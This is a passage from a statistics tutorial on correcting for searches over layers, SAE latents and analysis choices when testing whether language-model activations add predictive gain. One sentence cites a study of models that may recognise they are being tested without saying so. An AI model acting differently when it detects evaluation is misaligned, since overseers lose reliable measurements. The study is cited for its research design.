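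However, the baseline in the running example is nested inside all 128 larger models. Clark and McCracken (2010) point out in *Reality Checks and Comparisons of Nested Predictive Models* that neither White's results nor Hansen's apply in that case. The theory behind the bootstrap requires at least one model that does not contain the benchmark, because of the same degeneracy that affects DeLong's test for nested models.

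They propose a bootstrap that refits every model. In the simplest version, the researcher fits one model with all the candidate predictors and multiplies each of its residuals by a random number from a standard normal distribution. Adding the results to the baseline's fitted values gives new outcomes that only the baseline's predictors can explain. The researcher then reruns all the comparisons on these outcomes and records the largest statistic. In their simulations, this controlled false positives better and detected more real effects than the methods designed for non-nested models.

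The method applies to least-squares regression. For right-or-wrong labels, the closest equivalent is the maximum-statistic test above, with new labels drawn from the baseline. When there are only a few candidates, Clark and McCracken mention a simpler option from Hubrich and West. It applies Clark and West's correction to each candidate and compares the largest result with the simulated maximum of a set of normal variables.

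The reality check can still test the null hypothesis that the fitted models perform equally well, if the team trained all its models on other questions and now holds them fixed. It then tests whether any of the 128 larger models beats this particular baseline. It tends to be conservative, because useless features make a fitted model slightly worse.

### Corrected searches in 2026

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) looked for a direction in the activations of a small language model that separates true statements from false ones, using 45 pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". For each layer, he took the dominant direction among the differences between paired activations and scored it by cross-validation, keeping both sentences of a pair in the same fold. The best of 29 layers had an AUROC of 0.938.

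To build the null distribution, Vicidomini randomly swapped "true" and "false" within each pair, reran the scan over all 29 layers and kept the highest AUROC. Over 200 permutations, this maximum averaged 0.588, and its 95th percentile was 0.664. No permutation reached the observed 0.938, so the p-value was 1/201. Searching 29 layers on 90 sentences therefore raises the expected AUROC from 0.5 to almost 0.59 even when the labels are random.

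A null distribution applies only to the dataset that produced it. On a harder mixture of 250 pairs, the best AUROC was 0.638. This is below the 95th percentile of the null distribution from the 45 pairs, but the mixture's own null distribution again gave *p* = 1/201, because a high AUROC is less likely to occur by chance with more pairs. The test accounts for the search, but 0.938 is a maximum over layers, so it is probably still slightly too high. The test also compares the result with chance, not with a baseline that includes covariates.

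Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, ran a much larger search, testing 1,089 locations in a language model for accurate representations of demographic groups. These locations include 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The study covers 169 groups, such as Asian Hindus, in six families, such as combinations of age and political party. At each location, Robbani correlated the distances between the groups' activations with the distances between the groups' answers in real surveys.

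When Robbani shuffled the group labels, the best of 1,024 heads still reached a correlation of 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the family, in 5% of permutations. With the real labels, the best heads reached 0.45 to 0.74 and passed the maximum-statistic test in all six families, with p-values of 0.0155 or less.

To estimate the size of the correlations, Robbani then chose a head on three versions of the prompt and scored it on a fourth, and also chose a head on half the groups and scored it on the other half. For age and party, the best head's correlation fell from 0.74 to about 0.6. For race and religion, it fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32, although this family had also passed the significance test, and the choice of head was close to random from one split to the next. Few studies of activations report both a corrected p-value, which tests whether a correlation exists, and a held-out estimate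 of its size.

A second experiment shows that a correction for searching over layers can still give misleadingly small p-values when results are grouped. Robbani replaced one group's activations with another's at each of 32 layers and checked whether the model's answers moved towards the second group's survey answers. Each family had 240 results from 12 pairs of groups. A maximum-statistic correction over layers that treated the 240 results as independent gave p-values below 0.05 in four of the six families. When Robbani flipped the signs of all results from a pair together, no family was significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.066.

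That p-value was for layer 11 in the family for race and political ideology. The first experiment had already pointed to layer 11, so Robbani also tested it as a single location fixed before the sweep. The uncorrected p-value was 0.0020, which passes a Bonferroni correction over the 12 tests of fixed locations. The effect at layer 11 was therefore significant when Robbani chose the layer beforehand, but not when it was selected as the best of 32. The maximum statistic gave no smaller a p-value here than Bonferroni over 32 layers, which would have given 0.064.

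A researcher can also avoid the correction by not choosing a layer. Braun reduces the results from all layers to one contrast fixed in advance, so his test needs no correction across layers. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) reports each of its 18 comparisons at the best layer and the best setting of a tuning parameter. As a check, it also counts the results at every layer without selection. Of 90 readings, 66 were positive, with a p-value of 0.004. If the readings were 90 independent coin flips, the p-value would be below 0.00001. The study's p-value is larger because many readings share subjects, and its test keeps those readings together.

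### Knockoffs for SAE latents

*Knockoffs*, a method for controlling the false discovery rate, give each latent an artificial rival. A knockoff copy has the same correlations with the other latents as the original, but the researcher generates it without using the labels. The researcher fits a regression on the originals and the copies together, then computes

*W*ⱼ = |weight of latent *j*| − |weight of its copy|.

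If a latent adds nothing to the others, it and its copy are interchangeable, so *W*ⱼ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of latents with *W* at or below −*t* therefore estimates how many useless ones have *W* at or above *t*. The procedure selects every latent above the smallest *t* for which

(1 + number with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this to latents that might indicate whether a film review was positive. Enkhbayar started with the 32,768 latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and kept the 512 with the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences. With *q* at 10%, the procedure selected 129 of the 512. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had a *W* at or below the negative of the threshold. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of highly active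 latents carry relevant information and the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations.

The error guarantee depends on the copies having the right distribution. Enkhbayar draws them from a normal distribution with the latents' estimated means and covariances, which cannot reproduce SAE latents because they are never negative and are often exactly zero. The third-ranked latent, for example, was active on only 5% of sentences, so its copy had a very different distribution. Copies drawn this way match the latents' linear relationships with each other but not their nonlinear ones. If sentiment depends nonlinearly on one latent, a second latent that tracks this nonlinear effect can beat its copy and be a false positive, even though it adds no information about sentiment beyond the first. The true false discovery rate could therefore be above 10%. The study does not test for this, which it could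 have done by, for example, repeating the analysis with random labels.

The screening step used only activations, so it did not bias the selection among the 512 latents, but it does limit the conclusion to them. The other 32,256 latents are less active on average, and some may respond to a narrow kind of praise or complaint.

Even among the 512 latents, it does not follow that 75% are noise. Knockoffs limit the share of false selections but not the number of real latents missed. They also test whether a latent adds information about sentiment beyond the other 511. If two latents both track praise, neither may add much to the other, so the procedure could leave out both even though each predicts sentiment well. When latents are closely related, their copies must also resemble the originals, which makes it harder for any latent to beat its copy.

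In the study, *W* was positive for 332 of the 512 latents, so at most 180 were negative. Useless latents should have a negative *W* about half the time, so at most about 360 latents (70%) were useless. The real share could be much lower, because a latent with a weak effect also has a negative *W* fairly often. Some useless latents will score lower than their copies by chance, so the negative values need no special explanation, such as Enkhbayar's suggestion that the latents with the lowest *W* are actively misleading.

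The study also used one random seed, and a different set of random copies would lead to a somewhat different list of selected latents. The reported 77.4% accuracy was measured on the training data, so it doesn't show how well the selected latents predict the sentiment of new sentences. In the running example, the team would also need to include length, confidence and difficulty in the regression and generate copies that depend on those covariates in the same way the real latents do.

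### Screening on one split and confirming on another

A team can avoid modelling the latents' distribution by splitting its questions into two sets. It ranks the latents on one set, tests the top few on the other, and corrects only for those few tests. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) uses this design, selecting latents on 7,063 prompts with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and measuring their effects on another 1,755.

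The second part of the data can test a stronger claim than the first. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) divided its data 60/20/20 for training SAEs, linking each latent to the word it most often precedes, and testing those links. On the last part, it removed a latent's contribution from the model and checked whether this hurt predictions of the linked word more than other predictions. It did for 45% of the strongly linked latents and for 0.5% (about 2 of 405) of control latents that were active about equally often. Each test used a cut-off of 1.96 with no correction for multiple testing, but the matched controls show that the test rarely succeeded by chance.

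Guo and colleagues also found that changing latents with a strong statistical link to a behaviour often has little effect on it. In one example, removing the top-ranked latent barely changed the model's probability of answering "Turkish", while removing the 23rd-ranked latent raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Even a confirmed held-out gain is therefore evidence only that a latent helps predict the behaviour.

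Splitting the questions makes the estimates less precise, which cancels the benefit in the running example. Suppose the team screens 16,384 latents on 300 questions and tests the top 20 on the other 200. The cut-off falls from 4.52 to 2.81, but the standard error rises from 0.006 to 0.0095, so a gain still has to reach about 0.027 to be significant. A latent with a true gain of 0.015 would also have only about a 14% chance of making the top 20. Its chance of making the top 20 and then reaching significance would be below 2%, no better than with Bonferroni on all 500 questions. Splitting is more attractive when there are many more questions, or when the team tests only one or two latents on the second set.

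### Estimating the gain after the search

The split design also gives an unbiased estimate, from the second part, of the gain for any latent chosen in the first, provided the team reports all the latents it carried forward. If the team has no second part, it can widen the interval to account for the whole search. With a Bonferroni correction over 128 locations, the 95% interval for each location is its gain plus or minus 3.55 standard errors, or −0.006 to 0.036 for the best one. This interval is valid however the team chose the location, but it is still centred on the inflated gain of 0.015.

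*Post-selection inference* instead recalculates the distribution of the winner's gain given that it won. If the candidates have independent errors, the winner's z-score must be above the runner-up's. Under the null hypothesis, it therefore follows the part of the normal curve above that point. With a runner-up at z = 2.3, the p-value for the best location is

P(*Z* ≥ 2.5) / P(*Z* ≥ 2.3) = 0.0062/0.0107 = 0.58.

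With a runner-up at z = 1.0, the p-value is 0.0062/0.1587, or 0.04. The method is useful when one candidate scores far above the rest, which is unlikely among neighbouring layers. It also tests whether the selected location helps, whereas the maximum-statistic test checks whether any location does.

*Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to clusters that an algorithm finds in a neural network's internal representations. The calculation assumes normally distributed data with a known covariance and a network trained on other data. It also requires a selection procedure simple enough to trace mathematically, and a search that retrains and tunes 128 probes would be hard to trace. Such a method is needed for clustering because a cluster found in one half of the data has no exact counterpart in the other half. A team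 studying activations can usually split its data instead, because it can measure the same features, such as layer 18 and latent 4,021, in both halves.

### The cost in questions

A stricter cut-off requires more data to detect the same gain. In the running example, 500 questions give a standard error of 0.006, and the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. For a true gain δ at one location, the number of questions needed for 80% power is

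*n* = 500 × [(*z*_α/m + 0.84) × 0.006/δ]²,

where *z*_α/m is the one-sided cut-off for a p-value of α/*m*, and 0.84 is the value that a standard normal variable stays below 80% of the time. For a true gain of 0.015 and α = 5%, the formula gives:

| Test | Cut-off for z | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| One location named in advance | 1.64 | 500 |
| 128 locations, maximum statistic, correlation 0.9 | 2.39 | 840 |
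| 128 locations, Bonferroni | 3.36 | 1,400 |
| 16,384 latents, Bonferroni | 4.52 | 2,300 |

The second row uses the cut-off from the maximum-statistic test instead of *z*_α/m. The calculation treats the gain as fixed, although more training questions might also increase it.

Searching 16,384 candidates instead of 128 requires about 60% more questions, while halving the true gain requires four times as many. The gain assumed in planning therefore matters more than the number of candidates, and a team that uses the gain of the winner from an earlier search will probably plan too small a study. If the true gain were 0.010 instead of 0.015, the team would need about 1,100 questions to test one named location, 3,200 with a Bonferroni correction over 128 candidates, and 5,200 with a correction over 16,384.

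A team with 1,000 questions could search 128 locations on 500 of them and test only the best location on the other 500. Suppose one location has a true gain of 0.015, the other 127 have none, and the errors are independent. The search picks the right location about 47% of the time, and the test detects its gain in 80% of those cases, for an overall success rate of about 38%. Testing all 128 locations on all 1,000 questions with a Bonferroni correction succeeds about 57% of the time.

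## Undeclared choices and repeated use of the test set

To correct for a search, a team needs a complete list of what it tried. The team in the running example can list its 128 locations, but it also chose which answers to leave out, which score to report and which covariates to put in the baseline. Its p-value may be too small even if it made each choice only once and for a good reason.

### When a single test is one of many

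Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that a researcher who runs only one test can still have a multiple-comparison problem. A p-value is a probability over all the datasets that could have come up under the null hypothesis, so it depends on which test the researcher would have run on each of them. If different data would have led to a different test, the calculation has to include that test, even though nobody ran it.

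Gelman and Loken write *T*(*y*; φ) for a test on data *y* whose details φ the researcher fixed in advance, and *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)) for a single test whose details depend on the data. "Fishing" means running many tests and reporting the best. They think most researchers do not fish but do let the data shape their one test. When critics raise the problem, these researchers truthfully deny fishing but wrongly conclude that their p-values are sound.

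Suppose half of the 500 questions are about mathematics and half about logic. The team plots the probe's score against the error rate, sees a clearer pattern for logic, thinks of a good reason for it, and tests the gain on logic questions only. The team would have tested mathematics instead if the pattern had been clearer there. If the probe is useless and the team always chooses the subject this way, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive up to 9.75% of the time (1 − 0.95²).

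Gelman and Loken discuss two psychology papers from the same journal and year on how women's behaviour varies over the menstrual cycle. One compared days 6–14 with all other days, while the other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the rest. Both found significant effects. Gelman and Loken do not accuse either team of trying several windows, but either window would have looked like the natural choice if the data had favoured it.

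A study can be criticized for analyses that nobody ran. Gelman and Loken agree that this sounds paradoxical, but argue that anyone who reports a p-value has already accepted this kind of reasoning. They add that the problem would be minor with large effects, large samples and precise measurements. A gain of 0.015 with a standard error of 0.006 is a small effect, measured imprecisely on a small sample.

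### Counting the choices

Suppose the team could reasonably have chosen any of these options:

| Choice | Options | Analyses so far |
|---|---|---|
| Layer and token position | 128 | 128 |
| Regularisation of the probe: penalize squared weights, absolute weights, or both | 3 | 384 |
| Score: AUROC or log loss | 2 | 768 |
| Covariates: all three, no difficulty, or length only | 3 | 2,304 |
| Exclusions: none, or answers cut off at the length limit | 2 | 4,608 |

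If the team had recorded this list, it could correct for the number of analyses. The Bonferroni cut-off would rise from z = 3.36 for 128 locations to z = 4.25 for 4,608 analyses. A maximum-statistic test would probably be less strict, because many of the analyses are nearly the same.

Without the list, the team can't compute either correction. Bonferroni requires the number of analyses. A z-score of 4 has a corrected p-value of 0.004 if only the 128 locations count and 0.15 if all 4,608 analyses do, and a reader of the paper can't tell which is right. The maximum-statistic test requires more than the number of analyses, because it repeats the whole search on every null dataset. A computer can rerun rules written in code, but people have to repeat any judgement they made after seeing the results. If the team dropped the cut-off answers because they looked odd in a plot, it would have to inspect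 a thousand plots of null data and decide honestly what it would have done each time.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated how often such freedom produces false positives. Their basic design compares two groups of 20 people with no real effect. For each situation, they drew 15,000 samples and counted how often at least one available analysis reached *p* < 0.05.

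| What the researcher may vary | False positives |
|---|---|
| Outcome: either of two correlated measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Sample size: add 10 people per group and test again | 7.7% |
| Covariate: adjust for gender, for its interaction with the treatment, or for neither | 11.7% |
| Conditions: run three and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| Outcome and sample size | 14.4% |
| Outcome, sample size and covariate | 30.9% |
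| All four | 60.7% |

If the four freedoms produced false positives independently, the combined rate would be about 36%. The simulated rate is much higher because every outcome can be combined with every covariate, sample size and set of conditions. The simulated figures are close to a worst case, since the simulated researcher always finds the significant analysis if there is one. A team that follows one path through the choices will have a lower false-positive rate, but nobody can calculate how much lower.

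Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment with 20 students. After adjusting for the ages of the students' fathers, they found that students who had listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than those who had listened to another song (*p* = 0.040).

### The choice of covariates

To discourage such results, Simmons and colleagues want authors who adjust for a covariate to report the result without it as well. This suits a randomized experiment, where adjustment doesn't change the average treatment effect and mainly gives the researcher a second chance at significance. But a held-out gain is measured over a baseline that includes the covariates, so dropping a strong one increases the gain even though the activations, probe and labels stay the same.

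The normal model used earlier for AUROC near its ceiling shows how large the effect can be. Suppose length and confidence together have an AUROC of 0.700, and adding difficulty raises it to 0.750. Difficulty averages 0.6 standard deviations higher among wrong answers than among right ones, and is unrelated to length and confidence within each group. Suppose also that there are two internal features. Within each group, both have a correlation of 0.5 with difficulty and are unrelated to length and confidence. One is only a noisy copy of difficulty, and the other also carries new information.

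| Baseline | AUROC of the baseline | Gain from the noisy copy | Gain from the informative feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, confidence and difficulty | 0.750 | 0 | 0.015 |
| Length and confidence | 0.700 | 0.014 | 0.052 |

If the team leaves difficulty out of the baseline, a worthless feature can look almost as good as the best candidate in the running example. The gain over this weak baseline is real, so nested cross-validation, a corrected p-value and a new set of questions would all confirm it, whereas a lucky result would usually disappear on fresh data.

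Gelman and Loken give an example with the same structure. A study had linked men's upper-body strength, measured by arm circumference, to their views on economic redistribution. In the two samples of college students, the coefficient for arm circumference disappeared once age was in the model.

The rule of Simmons and colleagues therefore needs to be reversed for held-out gains. A team that leaves out a covariate should also report the gain with it included, and should use the fullest reasonable baseline for its main result.

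### Learning from earlier test scores

A team can also overfit a test set by remembering earlier scores on it. Each score contains some information about the random error in the test set's answers, and a team that keeps whatever scored well fits its next model partly to that error. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) distinguishes between an experimenter who designs all the models before testing any of them and one who sees each score before designing the next model.

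When the models are fixed in advance, the inflation in the best score grows very slowly with the number of models. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes an attack by Blum and Hardt that uses the scores of earlier models and can inflate the *i*-th model's accuracy by an amount proportional to √(*i*/*N*), where *N* is the number of test rows.

For example, suppose half of 2,000 test answers are wrong, and someone guesses which ones by flipping a coin for each. If they do this 500 times, their best set of guesses will be about 53% accurate. But if they reverse every set that scored below 50% and then take a majority vote of all 500, the vote will be about 65% accurate on the same answers and 50% accurate on new ones.

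Ordinary feature selection can overfit a held-out set even when the researcher is honest. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 training rows and 10,000 held-out rows, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. They kept the features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and passed a threshold in both. They then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier, which was over 63% accurate on the held-out rows even though its true accuracy was 50%.

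Every feature in that classifier had passed a check on held-out data, and the mistake was to score the combination on the same rows. Dwork and colleagues point out that using cross-validation or a bootstrap in the checking step would not help, because the final score would still reuse the data. A team makes the same mistake if it confirms latents one at a time on its test set and then uses that set again to report the joint gain of those that passed.

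### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout that lets a researcher query a held-out set many times. The researcher can examine the training set freely but can access the held-out set only through the algorithm. In each query, the researcher assigns every row a number between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for an incorrect one, and requests the average. The researcher also sets a threshold *T*, a noise level σ and a budget *B*. The algorithm draws all its noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and has exponential tails.

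1. Add noise of scale 2σ to *T*.
2. For each query, compute the average on the training set and on the held-out set.
3. Add fresh noise of scale 4σ to the noisy threshold. If the difference between the two averages does not exceed the result, return the training average.
4. Otherwise, return the held-out average plus noise of scale σ. Reduce the budget by one and draw new noise for the threshold in step 1.
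5. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

If the two averages agree, the researcher learns only that, and if they differ, the noise hides the influence of individual rows. The proof relies on *differential privacy*, a theory developed to protect people's records in databases. If changing one row barely alters the probabilities of the algorithm's answers, a researcher can't use those answers to fit a model closely to particular rows. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of queries that overfit grows no faster than the square of that size.

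In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. When 20 of the features were informative, it still let the researcher find a good classifier.

The algorithm is much less useful for small gains. Under the simpler of the theorem's two conditions, answering 128 queries with an error of at most 0.01, a 5% chance of failure and a budget of one would require about 140 million held-out rows. Dwork and colleagues used less cautious settings in their experiments, with a threshold of 0.04, so the reported accuracy could be off by up to 0.04, more than twice the gain in the running example. The algorithm is also designed for averages over independent rows, so it does not apply directly to AUROC or to four answers to the same question.

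### Evidence from competitions and benchmarks

In 2014, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, an earlier paper from the same group, cited competitions on the website Kaggle as clear evidence that reusing a test set causes overfitting. Contestants submit models repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. A second test set, used only once, determines the final ranking.

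*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two sets of results in 120 competitions and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting". Recht and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by building new test sets for two image benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on one and 11–14% on the other, mostly because the new images were somewhat different, but the models' ranking stayed nearly the same.

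One explanation is that models trained for the same task make similar predictions, so thousands of submissions amount to far fewer independent attempts. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) offers another, which is that a test set is harder to overfit when there are many possible labels. An error detector has only two labels, so it lacks this protection.

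The problem is also usually modest in more recent experiments. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined searches over training settings and found no overtuning in about 60% of them. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect directly by training 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 random settings, then compared the test accuracy of the setting that did best on the test data with that of the setting that did best on the validation data.

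Choosing on test data raised accuracy by an average of 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10 (60,000 small images), depending on the type of network, and by 0.99 to 1.58 points on MRPC (about 4,000 sentence pairs). Most increases were smaller than the normal variation between runs, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that choosing on test data is relatively harmless when everyone does it, and encourage researchers to report it openly.

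The rankings survived because the search raised every network's score by a similar amount. Fregonara and colleagues' reassurance therefore does not extend to held-out gains like the one in the running example, where the team searches 128 locations for the larger model and none for the baseline, so the search inflates only the larger model's score. An increase of 1.0 to 1.6 points, as on MRPC, would be about as large as the gain, although accuracy and AUROC are not directly comparable. Fregonara and colleagues also note that random search ignores earlier scores, and that a researcher who learns from those scores could overfit more.

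### Written plans and sealed test sets

The most direct remedy is to reduce 4,608 possible analyses to one before seeing the results. In the running example, the team would *preregister* its analysis by writing and timestamping a plan that specifies the layer and token position, the penalty, the covariates and their curved terms, the score, the exclusions, the test and the number of questions. If the team excludes answers, it can also report the result with those answers included, which is another rule from Simmons and colleagues.

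A vague plan such as "Middle-layer activations predict errors beyond simple covariates" achieves little because it is compatible with hundreds of analyses. A plan is also less useful when the data are familiar. Gelman and Loken consider preregistration close to meaningless for public data that many people have already analyzed. A team that plans to test layer 18 on a popular benchmark because earlier papers found it worked there has already benefited from the benchmark's labels.

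Preregistration still seems rare in research on model activations. In his paper on benchmark contamination, Braun preregisters further experiments and states what would count against his hypothesis, but the preregistration does not cover the results he reports. He first tested his method on simulated data and replaced three design choices that failed, which let him explore without using up real questions. He widened the null distribution only after seeing results from real models, but his one significant finding was no longer significant after this change, so there is little reason to suspect he made it to get a better result.

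To use a *sealed test set*, the team sets aside some questions, preferably leaving the labels with a colleague, and runs one finished script on them once, after which the set is no longer sealed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), a study of models that may recognize a test without saying so, does this for the choice of layer by selecting each probe's layer on separate labelled data and keeping it fixed on every benchmark. This removes the search over layers, but ten probes and eleven token positions still leave up to 110 combinations to compare on the benchmarks.

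### Replication on new questions

Gelman and Loken suggest that researchers follow an exploratory study with a replication whose analysis they fix in advance. Nosek, Spies and Motyl did this after finding a large and significant relationship between political attitudes and perceptual judgement. They calculated that their new sample had over 99% power, but the replication gave *p* = 0.59. Their calculation used the first study's effect size, which was probably inflated.

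Replication is often easier with language models than with people, since the team can generate new questions, run the model overnight and mark the answers automatically. The questions must be new because four more answers to the old questions would repeat whatever was unusual about those questions. But if the new questions differ in style or difficulty, a failed replication is hard to interpret. The team can avoid this by generating all the questions at the start, by the same procedure, and leaving a random half unused until the replication.

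### Reporting every reasonable analysis

If the team has already made its choices and can't get new data, it can run all 4,608 analyses and report all the results, which is called a *multiverse analysis*. A *specification curve* displays these results by sorting the estimates from smallest to largest and marking which options produced each one, so readers can see whether the published gain is typical or extreme. The computation is manageable because the probes don't depend on the score or the covariates, and each training fold therefore needs only 768 different probes.

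The share of analyses with a positive gain is not a p-value, because all 4,608 analyses use the same 500 questions. To get a p-value, the team can simulate many sets of labels from the baseline with all three covariates and rerun every analysis on each set. They can then compare the observed median gain, measured in standard errors, with the median gains from the simulated sets. A feature that only tracks difficulty will also improve the weaker baselines on the simulated labels, so the test allows for that improvement.

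The curve can still mislead, because its shape depends on which analyses the team considers reasonable. In the running example, two-thirds of these analyses omit difficulty, so a feature that only tracks difficulty would have a positive expected gain in most of them. The team should therefore draw a separate curve for each set of covariates.

### Plans and exploration

Some researchers, including Gelman and Loken, worry that committing to an analysis plan in advance discourages discovery. Gelman and Loken write that their own most important hypotheses "could never have been formulated ahead of time", and they do not want statistical purity to "strait-jacket" science. The concern applies strongly to work on activations, where researchers often have no idea what a latent responds to until they have read dozens of examples. A team that had committed to layer 18 might also never notice a stronger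 signal at layer 25.

A team that plans one test can still explore other analyses freely. It only has to label those results as exploratory and use fresh data for any p-value. For example, it could try all 4,608 analyses on its 500 questions, report the best gain as exploratory, and then test that one analysis on new questions.

A confirmatory test is harder to run when labels are expensive, for example when a doctor has to mark every answer. The team may then have to publish the exploratory gain without one, along with the number of analyses it tried and the result for the fullest baseline.

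## What language-model studies found when they added internal features

Li and colleagues asked two language models multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity and tried to detect the wrong answers. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adding hidden states to a baseline raised its AUROC by 0.257. When the baseline also included the model's token scores and its consistency across repeated answers, adding them raised AUROC by only 0.029.

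To judge such a gain, a reader needs to know what the baseline contained, how the researchers chose the layer or latent, what their interval leaves out and how many comparisons they made. Five recent studies differ widely on these points.

### The same activations over different baselines

The full baseline of Li and colleagues combines five groups of covariates: the answer itself, its length and format, its text, the model's token scores and consistency, and the text of the prompt. A logistic regression turns each group into one score, and another regression combines the scores. The hidden states enter the final regression as a sixth score. They added 0.0289 over the full baseline for Qwen and 0.0596 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the multiple-choice questions, and 0.0016 and 0.0040 on recalling cybersecurity identifiers.

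The gain of 0.0596 shrank when Li and colleagues gave the baseline more of the visible text. At first, the baseline contained only the text of the option the model chose. Qwen usually replied with a single letter, but Llama wrote explanations with a median length of 886 characters. Adding these responses raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.7465 to 0.7689 but raised the combined model's only from 0.8061 to 0.8075. The gain fell to 0.0387 (95% interval 0.0264 to 0.0515), so about a third of the original gain had come from leaving the response out of the baseline.

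Removing the token scores and consistency measures had the opposite effect. Qwen's baseline AUROC fell to 0.5684, not far above chance, and the gain grew ninefold. But the combined model's AUROC fell from 0.8487 to 0.8251, so comparing the two detectors by their gains alone would favor the worse one.

Kirin measured a similar dependence on question difficulty. Its probe predicts whether Ouro-RLTT, a *looped* model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token, will answer logic puzzles correctly. In the main tests, the probe uses only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and only from responses that have not stated an answer by then. In older tests, it uses everything before the line with the final answer. The table shows how adding covariates to the baseline changed the gains in both studies.

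| Study and task | Narrower baseline | Gain | Added to the baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Qwen, multiple choice | No token scores or consistency | 0.257 | Token scores and consistency | 0.029 |
| Li and colleagues, Llama, multiple choice | No token scores or consistency | 0.222 | Token scores and consistency | 0.060 |
| Kirin, 48 tokens, first set | Token log-probabilities | 0.243 | Proof depth, prompt length | 0.073 |
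| Kirin, 48 tokens, second set | Token log-probabilities | 0.153 | Six facts about the question | 0.053 |
| Kirin, before the answer line, 599 questions | Length and confidence | 0.095 | Proof depth, prompt length | 0.032 |
| Kirin, before the answer line, 680 questions | Length and confidence | 0.111 | Proof depth, prompt length | 0.106 |

In five of the six rows, the fuller baseline removes about two-thirds or more of the gain. In the last row, difficulty hardly matters, although the 680 questions came from the same generator as the 599. The two gains over the fuller baseline differ by about 1.7 standard errors, so chance may explain the contrast.

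In the tests before the answer line, a probe can also do well by recognizing a finished answer rather than forecasting one. Kirin checked 1,557 answers and found that in 56% of them, the text the probe read already contained the correct conclusion. The later tests therefore stop after 48 tokens.

Three of the gains measured at 48 tokens or before the answer line are below 0.1 in the right-hand column, and all three have intervals that include zero. In the second set, only 59 of the 735 held-out answers were wrong. Kirin accurately calls the result unresolved, since the data are compatible with both no gain and a gain of 0.1.

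### Ways of combining predictors

A gain also depends on how well the researchers combine the predictors. Kirin's earlier method compressed 24,576 hidden-state numbers and a handful of covariates together using principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces many columns with a few that capture most of their variation. In one dataset, the covariates received only 0.011% of the weight, so the combined model scored the same as a model using the hidden states alone.

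The gain of 0.243 is therefore the AUROC of the hidden states minus that of the baseline, which Hewitt and colleagues call baselined probing. Kirin corrected this by compressing only the hidden states and adding the covariates afterwards. On the second set of questions, the hidden states alone scored 0.683 and the fuller baseline 0.681, so the old method would have shown a gain of about 0.002. The corrected model scored 0.734, a gain of 0.053. The correction seems to have raised the gain over the fuller baseline, and the drop from 0.153 is probably due to the added facts about the question.

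Baselines can lose information in the same way. In the multiple-choice task with Qwen, token scores and consistency alone had an AUROC of 0.8256, slightly better than the 0.8198 of the full five-group baseline. Measured against this single group, the gain from hidden states is 0.0231 instead of 0.0289. (Picking the best group after seeing the scores makes this comparison slightly too hard on the hidden states.)

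Before looking at the labels, Li and colleagues decided to tolerate a loss of up to 0.02 from combining the groups. They also added a stricter check, which requires the lower end of the gain's interval to exceed 0.02. Only one of the four main gains passes this check, Llama's on the multiple-choice questions, and it still passes when the baseline includes the full response.

Li and colleagues then split the recall task more strictly, putting all prompts that had produced the same fake identifier in one fold. The gain for Qwen rose from 0.0016 to 0.0142, but they could no longer show that the combined model beat a classifier that saw only the identifier. Some of the larger gain may therefore have come from repairing a poor baseline. They also wanted to confine each identifier, real or fake, to one fold, but could not because shared prompts and identifiers linked 99.2% of the records.

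Mishra and colleagues had a similar problem with a much smaller dataset. They predicted whether irrelevant details would make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct less likely to give the correct answer to physics problems. Each problem family has four versions that differ in one detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. They labeled a family sensitive if changing the detail lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5, a fall in probability by a factor of at least 1.65.

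Their combined baseline uses nine measurements, including prompt length, the log-probability of the answer and the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, a measure of its uncertainty about the next word. Adding hidden states raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772 on 135 families, a gain of 0.067. But a classifier fitted to entropy alone reached 0.727. The combined model with hidden states beats that by only 0.045, about a third less than its gain over the combined baseline.

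The combined model's higher AUROC also does not make it the best detector at every threshold. When Mishra and colleagues set the threshold so that 10% of stable families were wrongly flagged, the model with hidden states missed 71.4% of the sensitive families, while entropy alone missed 64.3%.

### Cheap predictors outside the baseline

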